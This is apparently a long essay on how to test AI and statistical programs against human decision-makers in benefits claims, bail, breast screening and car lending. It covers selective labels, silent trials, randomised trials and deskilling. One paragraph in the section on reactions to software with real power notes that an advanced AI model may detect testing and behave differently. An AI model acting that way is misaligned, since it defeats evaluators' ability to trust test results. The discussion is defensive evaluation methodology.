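Agreement is even more misleading when the human decisions serve as the answer key. If reviewers err on 5 percent of claims, a program that copied all their decisions would score 100 percent, and a program that never made a mistake would score 95. No program could outscore the reviewers on this measure, because it would lose points for every human error it corrected.

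*Golem.AI*, an essay on this problem, compares it to the *experimenter's regress*, an idea popularised by Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch. Scientists judge a new instrument by whether it gives the correct result, but they may need a working instrument to know what the correct result is. The essay also describes a harder version, in which evaluators of software meant to outperform people need a standard of good decisions that does not come from human decisions. For sentencing or hiring, there may be no such standard. Asking more careful people to supply the answers does not solve the problem, since someone still has to trust that careful people decide better.

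Many decisions can be checked against facts that do not depend on the decision-maker's opinion, such as whether a released defendant came to court or what a claimant earned according to payroll records. Training software on human decisions is less of a problem than grading it by them. A program trained on the work of a hundred caseworkers may average out their individual lapses and end up better than most of them, though it will probably keep the mistakes they share. Testing whether it is better requires a measure independent of their decisions.

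Accuracy is harder to measure in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers acknowledged that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they used the judges' average as the benchmark. All the models came closer to it than the judges typically did, which the researchers took to mean that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately.

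A program can be closer to the judges' average than the judges typically are and still be further from the right sentence. Suppose three judges give 4, 6 and 11 years, for an average of 7, and a program gives 8. The program is 1 year from the average, while the judges are 2.7 years from it on average. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the program is off by 4 years and the judges by only 3 on average. The study is good evidence that the models were more consistent, which is worth having, but consistent decisions can share a bias. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which models judging sexual assault cases varied less than human jurors but showed the same psychological biases.

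### Experiments with AI judges

Other experiments compare how models and judges respond to changes in a case. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The portrayal of the defendant had influenced the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the portrayal, as law students had done. Posner and Saran also tried telling it to consider sympathy and asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but neither prompt made it decide like a judge.

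In a second experiment, judges had to choose which state's law applied to a car accident case, some under a fixed rule and others under a flexible standard. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions of 61 federal judges, and no evidence that sympathy did. In their own summary, posted by Lutzi (2023) in *Law Matters*, the researchers add that the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs, and that those with the flexible standard tended to apply the older fixed rule anyway. When Posner and his collaborators gave AI models this task, the models applied the law consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

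In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed their answers little. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid. These models are more than a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.

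Whether strictness counts in a model's favour depends on what judges should do. A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the first experiment shows either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom". On the first reading, a defendant's fate should not depend on being likeable, and the model does what judges promise to do. On the second, experienced judges know when following a precedent would produce an injustice. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that a language model drafted and they edited, favours the second reading, because the model resembled students and most people think judges are better at judging than students.

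The comparison with students is weak evidence, since students may be unfit to judge for reasons unrelated to their respect for precedent. The car accident experiment also counts against the second reading. If judges departed from the law out of mercy, sympathy should have affected their decisions there too, but the study detected no such effect. Katz and Zamir's results are a more serious problem for the models. Some laws, like the "undue hardship" standard for cancelling student loans, require balancing, and a program that cannot do this misapplies them. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance, for each law in the test, whether sympathetic circumstances may count, and treat a departure from the strict rule as an error only under laws where they may not.

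### The same decisions with different effects

A program that made exactly the same decisions as the people it replaced could still have different effects. In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Blass uses a concept from computer science, in which two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* if an observer cannot tell their outputs apart. Whether they are equivalent therefore depends on who is observing and what they look at. For example, a sleeping child cannot tell whether a parent or a dishwasher washed the glasses, but the parent can. Much of the writing on AI judges covers only rulings and the reasons for them, and so leaves out the effects on everyone else.

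Blass gives the non-software example of the US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which aimed to make judges' sentences more consistent. But more predictable sentences also changed the choices of prosecutors and defendants, and most defendants ended up taking plea deals rather than going to trial. An automated court could have a similar effect. If both sides can run the program before filing a case, many will settle, and the public will lose the hearings and rulings those cases would have produced.

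At the benefits agency, a caseworker who refuses a disability claim might mention a housing grant that the applicant could get. A program that refuses the same claim for the same reason may leave her worse off if it doesn't mention the grant. Evaluators should therefore count how many people apply, give up, appeal or find other help, as well as the decisions themselves. Some of these effects will appear only after the program has the authority to decide claims.

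### Fixing the measures in advance

The benefits agency might get these results for every 1,000 claims:

| | Caseworkers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, at $8,000 each | 30 | 35 |
| Wrong approvals, at $2,000 each | 20 | 5 |
| Harm from errors | $280,000 | $290,000 |
| Average wait, at $5 per claim per day | 40 days | 2 days |
| Harm from delay | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Running cost | $120,000 | $5,000 |
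| Total | $600,000 | $305,000 |

The program makes fewer errors (40 against 50), but they do slightly more harm. Once the agency includes delay and expense, the program costs about half as much. An official who saw these figures before choosing a measure could justify either policy. To prevent that, the agency can settle the following points before the test begins:

1. *Right answers.* For each type of decision, say where the correct answer will come from: later events, outside records, or examiners who do not know who decided. Report questions that have no agreed answer separately.
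2. *Baseline.* Use the staff and tools the agency would otherwise have. Report the best tenth of staff, and staff who see the program's advice, as separate comparisons.
3. *Error costs.* Put a figure on each kind of error, after consulting the people who would suffer from it, and publish the result under a few other plausible figures too.
4. *Groups.* Choose the groups and the error that matters most. The agency might require that the program wrongly refuse no larger a share of qualified applicants in any group than caseworkers do.
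5. *Delay and expense.* Measure the time to a final decision, including appeals, and the full cost, including audits and repairs. Report these separately from errors as well as in the total.
6. *Limits.* Decide which harms no saving can offset. If the agency rules out any increase in wrong refusals, the program in the table fails, however fast and cheap it is.
7. *Margin.* State how large a lead the program needs, and publish the whole plan. Neither the supplier nor the managers whose budget depends on the result should be able to change it.

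## Testing before the software has any power

Once the benefits agency has fixed its measures, it can learn a lot about its program without letting it affect anyone. It can rerun past cases by giving the program old files and comparing its decisions with what caseworkers decided and what happened afterwards. It can then try *silent running*, in which the program decides live cases but nobody acts on its decisions. Both designs are cheap, because the staff carry on as before, and both can expose a bad program before it harms anyone. They are much less useful for proving that a program is better than people.

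### Rerunning past cases

In a few days, the agency could run its program on 500,000 claims from the past five years. If the program and the caseworkers agreed on 97 percent of them, they would disagree on 15,000, and senior examiners could work out the right decision for a random sample of those.

The agency must give the program each file as it stood on the day of the decision. Otherwise the program may benefit from a medical letter that arrived a month later. The agency should also leave out any claims the designers used to build it. A language model's training data may include an old court case and its outcome, so a court should test the model on cases that ended after the model's training cutoff.

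Reruns are harder to score when the right answer depends on what a person does next. A court can find out whether a defendant would come back only if the judge releases them. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the decision itself determines which outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) anyone can observe. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine, where hospitals have test results only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. The benefits agency is better off, since a refused claimant's payslips and medical records still exist and an examiner can check them.

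Evaluators can underestimate risk if they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. Suppose a hundred defendants have identical files. The judge sees that 50 of them have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back, and releases those 50, of whom 5 miss court. The judge jails the other 50, of whom 20 would have missed court. The records show a 10 percent risk for people with this file, although the true figure is 25 percent. A program that relies on the records would release all hundred, and 25 of them would miss court. Evaluators who filled in the missing outcomes from the same records would expect only 10. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring what decision-makers privately know leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

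### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), is the best-known attempt to get around selective labels. It examines bail decisions in New York City, using data on about 1.46 million arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, of which about 758,000 led to a decision on pretrial release. The researchers trained a program on the defendants whom judges had released, using facts such as the current charge and criminal record to predict who would miss court.

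To deal with the missing outcomes, they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. The choice of judge is close to random among New York cases heard in the same courtroom, on the same shift and day of the week, in the same month. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, and the defendants released by lenient judges show how some of the people a strict judge would have jailed behave when free. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

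| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Lenient judge, then program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailed | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Released | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Released and missed court | 9 | 18 | 6 |

In the last column, the program jails the 30 people with the highest predicted risk among the 90 the lenient judge released. The court knows what all 90 did, so evaluators can count the missed hearings among the remaining 60 without guessing. The strict judge jailed the same number of people but had three more missed hearings, so the program was better at choosing whom else to jail.

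This comparison works in only one direction, because it doesn't test the program on the 10 people the lenient judge jailed, some of whom the program might have freed. It also tests the judge and the program combined, and the judge may have picked out those 10 because of something that happened in the courtroom, which the program could not have known.

The study's headline figures came from simulations in which the program ranked all the defendants itself. It could have reduced missed hearings by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed hearings. Some of the people it would have freed had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records.

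### The disputed assumptions

Critics have concentrated on what judges know, whom they never release and what they are trying to achieve.

A judge may know things that the records leave out, such as which relatives came to court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact results only by assuming that the recorded facts account for any link between a judge's choice and the defendant's behaviour, and that every type of defendant has some chance of release. Without those assumptions, it gives a range of possible results for certain ways of weighing errors.

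Differences in leniency can make such a range narrower. In the table above, 18 of the lenient judge's hundred defendants are known to have missed court, and the 10 in jail might all have done so or none of them. The total is therefore between 18 and 28. The strict judge's hundred are similar people, and 9 of them missed court after release, so between 9 and 19 of the 40 in jail would have done the same. That is 22.5 to 47.5 percent. Without the lenient judge, the range would have been 0 to 100 percent. A trial that assigns the software's advice at random can also limit the range, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

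Even the most lenient judges provide no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would jail, such as those facing the gravest charges. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that when experts agree this firmly, it is unreasonable to assume that every kind of case has some chance of an observed outcome. It suggests training the program on the experts' decisions in those cases and on outcomes in the rest. That may be a sensible way to build a program, but it will then copy the judges where they are most confident, so evaluators should leave those cases out when comparing the program's decisions with the judges'.

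Judges may also care about more than missed hearings. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old because jail does more damage to the young has not necessarily misjudged the risk. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, reanalysed the same city's data with this in mind. They used a test from Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), which checks whether any set of preferences, combined with any private information, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. If none could, the judge is making systematic mistakes about risk.

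The 25 judges with the most cases decided 243,118 cases between them, and at least 20 percent of these judges failed the test because they did too little to distinguish high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. The true share could be higher, because a judge fails only if the test's assumptions leave no room for doubt. Rambachan and Ludwig then simulated using a statistical rule in place of the judges who failed. The rule's results were at least as good as the judges' own across a range of views about how harmful jailing people and missed hearings are.

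The test must still assume that judges' preferences depend only on a few recorded facts, such as the defendant's race and age or whether the charge is a felony, because preferences that could depend on everything could explain any decision. This assumption might fail for a defendant who looks after a small child. She may be more likely to miss a hearing, and jailing her also does more harm, so a judge who releases her could look like a poor predictor while making a defensible choice.

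The New York evidence is fairly strong that some judges rank defendants badly. The headline percentages are less secure, because they depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They also apply only if judges always follow the program's recommendations, and they come from a bail system that New York changed substantially in 2019.

### Silent running

A rerun uses records that somebody has already collected and tidied. Live files arrive late, incomplete and in unexpected formats, and the people in them may differ from those of five years ago. Silent running tests the program under these conditions. The agency would proceed as follows:

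1. *Fix the version.* Nobody retrains or adjusts the program during the test. If it needs a repair, the agency makes the repair and starts a new record, because the old results describe a different program.
2. *Record the program's decision before the caseworker decides.* The agency stores it with the time and a copy of the file as it stood. Otherwise the program might pick up hints from the caseworker's notes.
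3. *Hide the decision.* Caseworkers who can see it may follow it or react against it, and they then stop being an independent baseline.
4. *Wait for outcomes.* Some take days, like a missed hearing, and others take years, like a successful appeal.
5. *Study every disagreement.* Examiners work out who was right and why, using the blind review described earlier.

Researchers can use the same records in later trials. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that evaluators can know what the software recommended even when the person never saw it, as long as the software ran silently and the system recorded the result.

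Silent running does not remove the problem of selective labels, because the judge's decision still takes effect.

| Judge | Program | Defendants | What the court learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 650 | Whether each one returned |
| Release | Jail | 90 | 36 missed court and 54 returned |
| Jail | Release | 60 | Nothing |
| Jail | Jail | 200 | Nothing |

The last row doesn't affect the comparison, because the program and the judge made the same decision there. Among the 90, the program was wrong 54 times and the judge 36 times. Let *m* be the number of the 60 who would have missed court. The program is wrong about those *m* people and the judge about the other 60 − *m*. If both kinds of error count equally, the program makes fewer mistakes when 54 + *m* is less than 36 + 60 − *m*, that is, when *m* is below 21.

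The court can now ask more specifically whether fewer than 35 percent of those 60 people would have missed court. If estimates based on differences in leniency range from 15 to 30 percent, the program did better. If they range from 25 to 50 percent, more silent running of the same kind is unlikely to answer the question, because the same kind of outcomes will be missing no matter how many defendants are included.

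### A program that failed on new patients

Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto developed a program that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine, would need surgery. Many of these children have repeated scans for years, and some have painful tests that expose them to radiation. A reliable prediction could spare them much of this. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the program on new patients between August and December 2020. The clinical team treated the children as usual, without seeing the program's predictions.

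The table gives the results for the version that used only images. The AUROC is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery higher than a randomly chosen one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Sensitivity* is the share of kidneys needing surgery that the program flagged, and *specificity* is the share of kidneys not needing surgery that it cleared.

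| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same cases after a repair | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the program flagged nearly all 523 kidneys, although 387 of them did not need surgery. Anyone looking only at sensitivity would have thought the program had improved.

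The researchers first suspected that differences between the old and new patients explained the program's poor performance. The new children were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks against 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the program each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped, raising the AUROC to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEGs before the program read them restored most of its performance. The researchers then retrained the program on the old and new cases together. They tested it on 711 kidneys from a later group of patients, because they had already used the first new cases to find the fault.

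The failure harmed no children, which is the main argument for silent running. However, the repaired program would still have flagged almost half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The study also counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it, a decision that depends partly on their judgment and the family's wishes. The trial could therefore show that the program predicted the surgeons' decisions, but not that it made better ones.

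*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on medical AI after the development stage. The search found 1,214 records, but only 18 studies qualified, including the Toronto one. Good results on past patient records often failed to carry over to new patients or other hospitals. But one program, which researchers monitored in real time with its output hidden from doctors, stayed stable even as conditions changed. In another study, overall performance hardly moved even though the data shifted in ways that mattered clinically, so an agency should look at results for separate offices and groups as well as the total.

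Eighteen studies, many of them in radiology and most from rich countries, are too few to estimate how often programs fail in this way. El Arab and colleagues also cite another 2026 review, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that hospitals use inconsistent terms for silent trials and have no formal guidance on how to run them. But a failure caused by something as local as a file format supports the argument by McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, that AI should be evaluated in the place that will use it. A benefits agency should not rely on another agency's silent trial of the same program.

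### Reactions to software with real power

Some problems appear only when a program's decisions take effect. Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for predictions that change what they are meant to predict. Silent running measures the program's errors on the claims people submit while caseworkers decide. Once the program decides, people may submit different claims, and its errors on those claims are the ones that will affect the public. Records from before the change contain little information about how people will respond to it.

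Cheating is the most obvious response, since applicants in the gaming model described earlier fake a score only when they can gain from it. Suppose the program handles 100,000 claims a year and gets 3,000 wrong in silent running. After it gains sole authority, 4 percent of applicants submit a false claim containing a trick that works 70 percent of the time. That adds 2,800 wrong approvals a year, nearly doubling the program's errors. Testers can measure how often such a trick works by paying people to attack the program, but they can't learn how many applicants will try it from those attacks or from a longer silent run.

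Honest responses can also mislead evaluators. If a hospital program warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors prevent it with treatment, the warning looks like a false alarm. One study in El Arab and colleagues' review found that successful programs can appear to get worse for this reason. If the hospital retrained the program on those records, it might learn to stop giving useful warnings. Because nobody acts on the warnings during silent running, it avoids this problem but cannot show whether acting on them would have helped.

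An advanced AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make a good test record weaker evidence of how it will behave in service. Silent running is less exposed to this problem than a set of invented cases, because the files are real. The agency can help by keeping the instructions and file format identical in the test and in service, and by continuing to compare the model with caseworkers after it gains authority. Simple risk scores and programs that apply written rules do not raise this concern.

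### When to move on

A rerun gives stronger grounds for rejecting a program than for approving one. If the program does worse than the caseworkers even under the most favourable plausible assumption about the missing outcomes, the agency should repair or drop it. If the program could be better than the caseworkers, silent running is worth the modest cost, and the agency can begin it without settling every argument about old records.

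When to end silent running depends on what remains uncertain. The agency should continue while examiners are still finding new kinds of error, or while it has few results for a repaired version of the program. It should also wait until the program has handled claims from the busiest months and from every office that will use it. After that, if the main doubts are about cheating or about people whose outcomes nobody can observe, more months of the same test will do little to resolve them. Waiting can also mean more wrong decisions. If caseworkers err on 5 percent of 100,000 claims a year and the program would err on 3 percent even after people had adapted to it, each additional year of silent running means 2,000 more errors.

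## Comparing people and software by random assignment

By randomly choosing which claims the software affects, the benefits agency can learn how caseworkers respond to its recommendations and what happens to people who get a different decision because of them. Silent running cannot show either. If the agency tosses a coin for each claim, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, such as how clearly applicants describe their injuries. If the results then differ by more than chance can explain, the software is the likely cause.

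An institution can have people decide every case but show them the software's recommendation in a randomly chosen half, or it can let the software decide that half by itself. The first kind of trial is easier to run, because the same people remain legally responsible for every decision, but it gives only indirect evidence about replacing them.

### The Dane County bail trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, newly arrested people appear before a court commissioner, who acts as the judge at this stage. The commissioner can grant a *signature bond*, which lets them go without paying anything, or set cash bail, which they must deposit before leaving jail. In 2017 the county introduced the PSA, the pretrial risk score mentioned earlier, partly because of concerns about racial disparities. The score uses a person's age, criminal history and current charge. It rates the risk of a new crime and the risk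 of a missed hearing from 1 to 6, and flags people with a higher risk of violence. A formula then combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

The county agreed to test the score with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the score and the recommendation in a random half of hearings. After two years of follow-up, Griffin, Danser and colleagues reported the results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* in January 2024, more than six years after the trial began.

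Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. The table shows their decisions about people whose rating for the risk of a new crime was 5.

| Decision | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes did not lead to better results. People committed new crimes in 28 percent of the cases with the score and 27 percent of those without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant change in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness.

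Griffin and colleagues conclude that the score "simply had no effect", which is slightly too strong. An interim dataset of 1,891 cases covered about 40 percent of the trial, so the whole trial had roughly 4,700. With that many cases, chance could shift the difference in new crimes by about 2.5 percentage points either way. A small benefit or harm is still possible, but a large effect is unlikely.

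### Why nothing improved

The researchers offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the score was poor at predicting who would miss court. Among those who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. Moving cash bail from low scorers to high scorers then changes who has to pay but prevents few missed hearings.

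The other explanation is that bail hardly affects what people do. The researchers estimate that it changes the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested, who would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. Among people with a rating of 5, the score moved about 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5 percent of those 13 respond to bail, the change prevented misbehaviour by 0.65 people per 100. A program that identified every responsive person could have prevented misbehaviour by at most 5 people in 100, and by fewer in practice, because commissioners were already setting cash bail for some of those 5.

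An institution should therefore check whether its decision affects the outcome before it spends years testing whether people or software decide better. If the 5 percent estimate is right, the county will learn more about cash bail than about software from the trial, and it has reason to question requiring cash bail at all. This is less of a problem for benefits claims, since refusing a qualified applicant harms her whatever she does next.

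### Judge, judge with score, and score alone

In a paper published in *PNAS* in September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the interim data to test whether the judge alone, the judge with the score, or the score alone made the fewest mistakes. When the outcome is new crime, they count a signature bond as an error if the person then commits a new crime, and cash bail as an error if the person would not have committed one on a signature bond. The problem of selective labels applies here because nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done without it.

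Random assignment solves this problem when the comparison is between the judge with the score and the judge without it. Imagine 1,000 hearings in each half of a trial, with these invented results:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 550 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 190 | 170 |

Showing the score prevented 20 errors of the kind in the second row, but it also caused some needless cash bail. Because the hearings were divided at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If 10 fewer of them got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, then 10 more got cash bail they did not need, so showing the score prevented 10 errors overall. Evaluators can work this out without knowing the total number of needless bails in either half. The reasoning fails if the score affects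 people other than through the judge's decision, for example because a judge mentions a high score and frightens someone into behaving.

In the real data, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it, but the error rate did not measurably change. The researchers also looked for the types of case in which showing the score would help most. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high ratings for the other risks, which cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

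The score was never used alone to decide a case, which makes it harder to compare with the judge. But its recommendation is on record for every hearing, and the two can differ in accuracy only where the judge's decision differed from that recommendation. In a preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues report the numbers for the 943 hearings in which the judge did not see the score.

| Judge | Score | Hearings | Judge's errors | Score's errors |
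|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Same as the score | Same as the judge |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | *a* | 195 − *a* |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 89 − *k* | *k* |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Same as the score | Same as the judge |

Here *a* is the number of the 195 who committed a new crime, which the court can count. The number of the 89 who would have committed one on a signature bond is *k*, which nobody knows. The score's errors minus the judge's are

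(195 − *a* + *k*) − (*a* + 89 − *k*) = 106 − 2*a* + 2*k*

Since *k* cannot be negative, the score must have made more errors than the judge if *a* is below 53. If *a* were 40, for instance, the score would have made at least 26 more errors. If *a* were 70, the score would have made fewer errors than the judge only if *k* were below 17.

The other half of the trial can narrow the possibilities. When the judge saw the score, 543 of the 613 people for whom it recommended a signature bond got one, a larger share than the 510 of 599 in the half without it, so the court observed how more of these people behaved on a signature bond. Suppose 120 of the 543 and 100 of the 510 committed new crimes (both numbers are invented). Then at least 120 of the 613, or 19.6 percent, would commit a crime on a signature bond. The 599 are similar people, so they should include at least 117 who would do so, of whom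 only 100 appear among the 510. At least 17 of the 89 who did not get a signature bond would then have committed a crime on one, and the score is certainly worse than the judge whenever *a* is below 70, not just below 53. Ben-Michael and colleagues tighten the limits further by comparing people with similar records, and allow for chance.

The result also depends on the relative harm of the two errors. If a needless cash bail is *w* times as bad as a new crime, using the score causes 106*w* − (1 + *w*)(*a* − *k*) more harm than using the judge. At *w* = 2, the score is certainly worse whenever *a* is 70 or less, even without the extra information about *k*.

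With the real data, following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did, and the researchers found no clear difference in the other kind of error. The judge was clearly better if a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. At lower ratios, down to 0.01, neither was clearly better. People who think a new crime is much worse than a needless bail could therefore reasonably consider the comparison unresolved.

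The researchers then tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, on the same cases. They told it to act as a Dane County judge and gave it the facts used to calculate the score. Like the score, it did worse than the judge by recommending too much cash bail. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models and was given only a dozen facts about each person, so this is weak evidence about what software can do now. But the method works for any program that can decide the old cases, so evaluators could compare a newer model with the judge without running another trial, provided the model had not been trained on the trial's published data.

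These findings come from one county and less than half of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The definition of an error also treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would also commit the crime after paying bail. If only 5 percent of people respond to bail, many of the decisions counted as correct did not prevent a crime.

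The result conflicts with the study of a mid-Atlantic city described earlier, in which 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. The two places had different judges and used different scores, and the studies counted errors differently, so neither result would necessarily hold in another court.

### Breast screening

Software has done better as an adviser in medicine. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual two radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common with AI.

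Cancer screening has two advantages over bail decisions as a use for software. Further tests can show whether a suspicious shadow is cancer, so radiologists and software designers can learn from their mistakes. Also, a correct finding leads to treatment, which often changes the patient's outcome.

The evidence on patients' health is less certain than the detection figures. Software can find more cancers by picking up small tumours that would never have caused harm. A fall in cancers that appear between screenings is a better sign of benefit, because these are usually cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

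The software in the trial assisted radiologists by sorting the images by risk and marking suspicious areas, and at least one radiologist still read every image. In earlier results from the trial, this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. A hospital could reasonably use the software in place of a second reader for most women, but the trial doesn't show what would happen if no radiologist read the images.

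### A lender that let software decide

To test replacement directly, an institution has to let software decide real cases. A large US car lender began doing this in 2013, and Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analysed the results in *Rise of the Machines*. Car dealers offered customers' loans to several lenders, who bid for them. The lender randomly assigned each application either to a human underwriter, who decided whether to bid and on what terms, or to a program that made these decisions without human involvement. According to slides by Jansen and colleagues, about 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

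The program's loans earned a profit of 29.1 percent of the money invested, compared with 26.4 percent for the underwriters' loans, a relative increase of 10.2 percent. Its borrowers were also 6.8 percent (1.6 percentage points) less likely to default. The program was only an equation from a statistical regression, a technique much older than modern AI.

Institutions often plan to give software the simple cases and keep people for the difficult ones. In this trial, the underwriters and the program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse while the program's stayed fairly steady.

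Some of the underwriters' losses probably came from their incentives. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers who wanted more than 125 percent of the car's value. Underwriters approved many risky loans just below that limit, at low rates to help them win the bidding. Three years later, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the program than for the underwriters. Here employees seem to have found a way around their employer's rule, and the program had no such incentive, although proponents of the fallibility argument treat manipulation as a danger of software.

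The trial is strong evidence that simple software can replace people profitably in this kind of work, but weaker evidence that the program made better decisions for anyone other than the lender. Part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers interest rates that were 0.44 percentage points higher on average. The researchers could observe repayment only on loans the lender made. About 58,000 of those loans were still being repaid when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit on them. However, the program's advantage was nearly as large among the roughly 19,000 loans old enough to have run their full term.

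The trial also provides little evidence about how people and software compare when the economy changes suddenly. Khoei (2026), in *When Models Fail*, asks why many lenders still employ underwriters if automation works so well, and proposes that people protect lenders when conditions change in ways the training data did not include. A trial can test this idea only if such a change happens while it is running.

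A benefits agency would have more trouble justifying a similar trial, because a lender mostly risks its own money while the agency would be risking people's incomes. It could reduce the risk by having the program and a caseworker decide each claim separately, and choosing between their decisions at random only when they disagree, since the other claims would get the same decision either way. The agency could also exclude claims in which a wrong refusal would leave someone without food or housing, though it would then learn nothing about the program's effect on those claims.

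### How people change during a trial

People who work with software for months may come to trust it too much, start ignoring it, learn from it, or lose skills they no longer practise. These changes can distort a trial. In Dane County, the same judge saw the score in some hearings and not in others, so a lesson from one hearing could have influenced the next. An earlier analysis found no evidence of this, but Wang and Baiocchi note that its test may have been too weak to detect it. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

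Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial should measure. The table gives invented results for caseworkers at the benefits agency in the third month of a trial.

| Caseworkers' experience of the program's advice | Correct decisions per 100 claims in month 3 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 90 |
| Got it for the first time in month 3 | 94 |
| Had it from the start | 92 |
| Had it in months 1 and 2, then lost it | 87 |

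The *global effect* compares caseworkers who have had the advice from the start with those who never had it, and is a gain of 2 correct decisions here. The *immediate effect* is the effect of the advice on first use, a gain of 4. The *habituation effect* is the difference between long use and first use, a loss of 2. The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The *skilling effect* compares people who have lost the advice with people who never had it. Here it is a loss of 3, which indicates *deskilling*, the loss of human ability after relying on software. A positive skilling effect would mean that the caseworkers had learned something from the program.

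An agency that measured only the global effect would see a small gain and might leave the system alone. The other effects show that the advice was twice as useful at first, so the agency should find out what went wrong. Caseworkers who increasingly accept wrong recommendations are relying on the program too much, while those who increasingly reject correct ones may be tired of it. If the immediate effect is harmful but habituation is beneficial, people need practice with the program before they use it on real claims.

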